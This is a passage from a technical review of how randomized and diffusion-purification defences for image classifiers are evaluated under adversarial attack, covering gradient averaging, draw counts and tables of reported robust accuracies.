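Sitawarin and colleagues then built a stronger defence from differentiable transformations, tuning the transformations' strengths to maximize robustness. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 70.8% under the usual averaged attack and 6.3% under their new attack. Later papers cite the study as having broken BaRT, but these figures are for the new defence.

The new attack is still PGD in l∞, but it changes three things:

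- It averages the logits over the draws and uses the margin loss without its floor, instead of averaging cross-entropy losses.
- It halves the gradient that passes through the residual blocks of the network, so that the direct connections around them count for more. This method came from work on transferring adversarial examples between networks.
- It steps along several running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory length.

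| Attack on the tuned defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| Averaged cross-entropy | 70.8% |
| New loss and reweighted gradient, no momentum | 51% |
| Momentum only | 23% |
| All three changes | 6.3% |

The new loss and the reweighting both reduced the variance of the gradient estimate, and together they lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Momentum, which averages gradients over steps instead of within them, lowered accuracy by about 48 points on its own. Stronger attacks generally had less variable gradients, but lower variance may not fully explain their strength, because changing the loss also changes what the attack optimizes.

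The improvement was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where at a budget of 8/255 the usual attack left 33.8% accuracy and the new one 29.9%. The new attack is also slow, needing more than a thousand iterations before accuracy levelled off. When Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 iterations of it for adversarial training, the defence reached 41.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 8.7% on Imagenette. Deterministic networks with ordinary adversarial training kept 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette.

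AutoAttack left 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette even with ten draws per gradient. Its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance in a single draw. Counting an image as broken after any error during the attack lowered accuracy only to 77.3%, so AutoAttack's standard settings are a poor test of a randomized defence like this one.

The original BaRT is harder to judge. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) kept its non-differentiable transformations and attacked it with averaged gradients and momentum. At an l∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 3.4% with one transformation, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. Another table in the paper lists 23.2% for ten transformations, so 43.5% is not a safe estimate of the defence's robustness.

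#### When averaging is needed at all

An attack that uses one random draw per step can break many randomized defences. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier attacks on five defences without averaging and adjusted the step size and number of steps. The table gives success rates and the number of gradients per image.

| Defence | With averaging | One draw per step |
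|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100% (30,000) | 99.0% (1,000) |
| Xie and colleagues, resizing and padding | 100% (30,000) | 100% (200) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 100% (5,000) | 100% (500) |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100% (100,000) | 98.4% (40,000) |
| Roth and colleagues | 100% (4,000) | 96.1% (4,000) |

As with Adam, many small single-draw steps can substitute for averaging within each step. Under a standard bound from optimization theory, which Sitawarin and colleagues cite, the error after T steps is of the order 1/T + s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Averaging n draws divides s by √n, but it also divides the number of steps by n if the total number of gradients N is fixed. The bound becomes n/N + s/√N, which is lowest with one draw per step (n = 1).

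The bound assumes a smooth, convex loss and well-chosen steps, conditions that don't hold for neural networks. Gao and colleagues found that averaging helped against strong Gaussian noise. In a targeted l∞ attack on smoothed ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%. With σ = 0.25, one draw per step worked well if the attack ran for long enough.

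*DRIFT* (2025) presents a more recent defence and compares 5, 10 and 20 draws per PGD step against it under l∞. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger budget, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so the true accuracy is probably lower than the 20-draw result.

#### Robustness that comes from errors

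Gao and colleagues also argue that random transformations appear to add robustness mainly because the network hasn't learned to handle them. In one experiment, they applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette and fine-tuned the network on transformed images. Clean accuracy rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate approached 100%.

They prove a version of this trade-off for inputs that are single numbers. The two classes have means of −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier outputs the sign. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1. The table gives the values of their formulas for an attack budget of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

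| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Withstand attack, of correct inputs | Withstand attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Refitted, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. By this measure, the noise improves robustness until the vote cancels the noise. Over all inputs, robust accuracy never exceeds that of the undefended classifier.

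### Purification by diffusion models

DiffPure and similar purification defences clean the image with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into images through many small denoising steps. Each step can add fresh noise, so one draw is a long chain of random computations.

Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through the whole chain of purification steps. Ordinary software stores every intermediate result to do this, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Evaluators have therefore used approximations. The simplest computes the gradient as if purification returned the image unchanged. The DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the path backwards and introduces errors.

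*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* avoids both by storing only the image and the noise at each step, then recomputing the steps one at a time during the backward pass. This about doubles the running time but keeps graphics memory use constant. The evaluation used 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 steps of PGD, with 20 draws per step. The table gives accuracy with 50 purification runs per prediction. The energy-based model, another generative model, cleans the image in 1,500 random steps.

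| Defence | Budget | Purification ignored in gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | l∞, 8/255 | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | l2, 0.5 | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Discrete diffusion | l∞, 8/255 | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Discrete diffusion | l2, 0.5 | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| Energy-based model | l∞, 8/255 | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| Energy-based model | l2, 0.5 | 73.1% | 41.8% |

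Both attacks average over 20 draws, so the difference comes from the gradients. DiffPure's developers had reported 70.6% under l∞, far above the 41.8% here.

DiffPure's l2 result, 77.7%, is close to the best that Scionis and colleagues measured for adversarially trained networks at the same budget, but the attack on DiffPure may have been too weak for this comparison. The paper gives a PGD step size of 2/255. If that is the l2 length of a step, 100 steps can move the input by at most 0.78, and only if they all point the same way. Noisy steps might never reach the full budget of 0.5.

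#### How many draws evaluations use

Recent work usually uses twenty draws per step, but the number of steps varies. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) tested a fixed sample of 512 images to save computation, and *NADD* (2026) used the adjoint method where full gradients were impractical. *TARO* (2026) tested both l∞ and l2 budgets with a one-step approximation of the gradient.

| Evaluation | Draws per step | PGD steps on CIFAR-10 | Gradients per image |
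|---|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Conquer* | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| *NADD* | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| *MEFA* | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| *TARO* | 20 | 20 | 400 |

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used only 8 draws and 20 steps on each of 240 recordings, because each draw requires running the whole defence. It also ignored the purification when computing gradients. The image results above suggest that such an attack can greatly overstate robustness.

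It is uncertain whether 20 draws are enough. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found a mean correlation of 0.17 between averaged gradients and the gradient for the particular noise used at test time. It concludes that averaging is insufficient and amounts to a transfer attack. But an attacker who cannot predict the defence's noise cannot follow the test-time gradient. The low correlation shows how much information the attacker lacks without knowing the noise, but it does not show that another permitted attack would do better.

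The correlation of 0.17 also allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. If the averages used 20 draws and single-draw gradients scatter independently around their mean, the random part of each gradient is about four times as long as the mean. The 20-draw average would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.73 with the exact mean, and a 100-draw average would have about 0.92. More draws could therefore strengthen these attacks noticeably.

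#### One success or a stable one

Lucky draws also distort the scores of purification defences. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, reported 46.9% robust accuracy at an l∞ budget of 8/255. When *MEFA* reran it and scored the final images on fresh noise, accuracy was 55.5% with one run per image and 61.6% with 50. Part of the change may be due to different test images.

*MEFA* also attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per prediction, accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 purifications, it stayed between 55.0% and 58.3%.

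*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a "worst-case" robustness of 14.1% for a diffusion purifier after 100 iterations of PGD. The attack ran for two days on two data-centre processors. A worst-case figure like this is not comparable with average accuracy or a vote over 50 runs.

All of these diffusion results, including those for l2, come from PGD at a fixed budget. Under Foolbox's default limits, the Carlini-Wagner attack could require 180 million evaluations of the denoising network for one image, assuming 20 draws per attack step and 100 denoising steps per draw. That is 450 times as many as 200 steps of PGD would need with the same number of draws.
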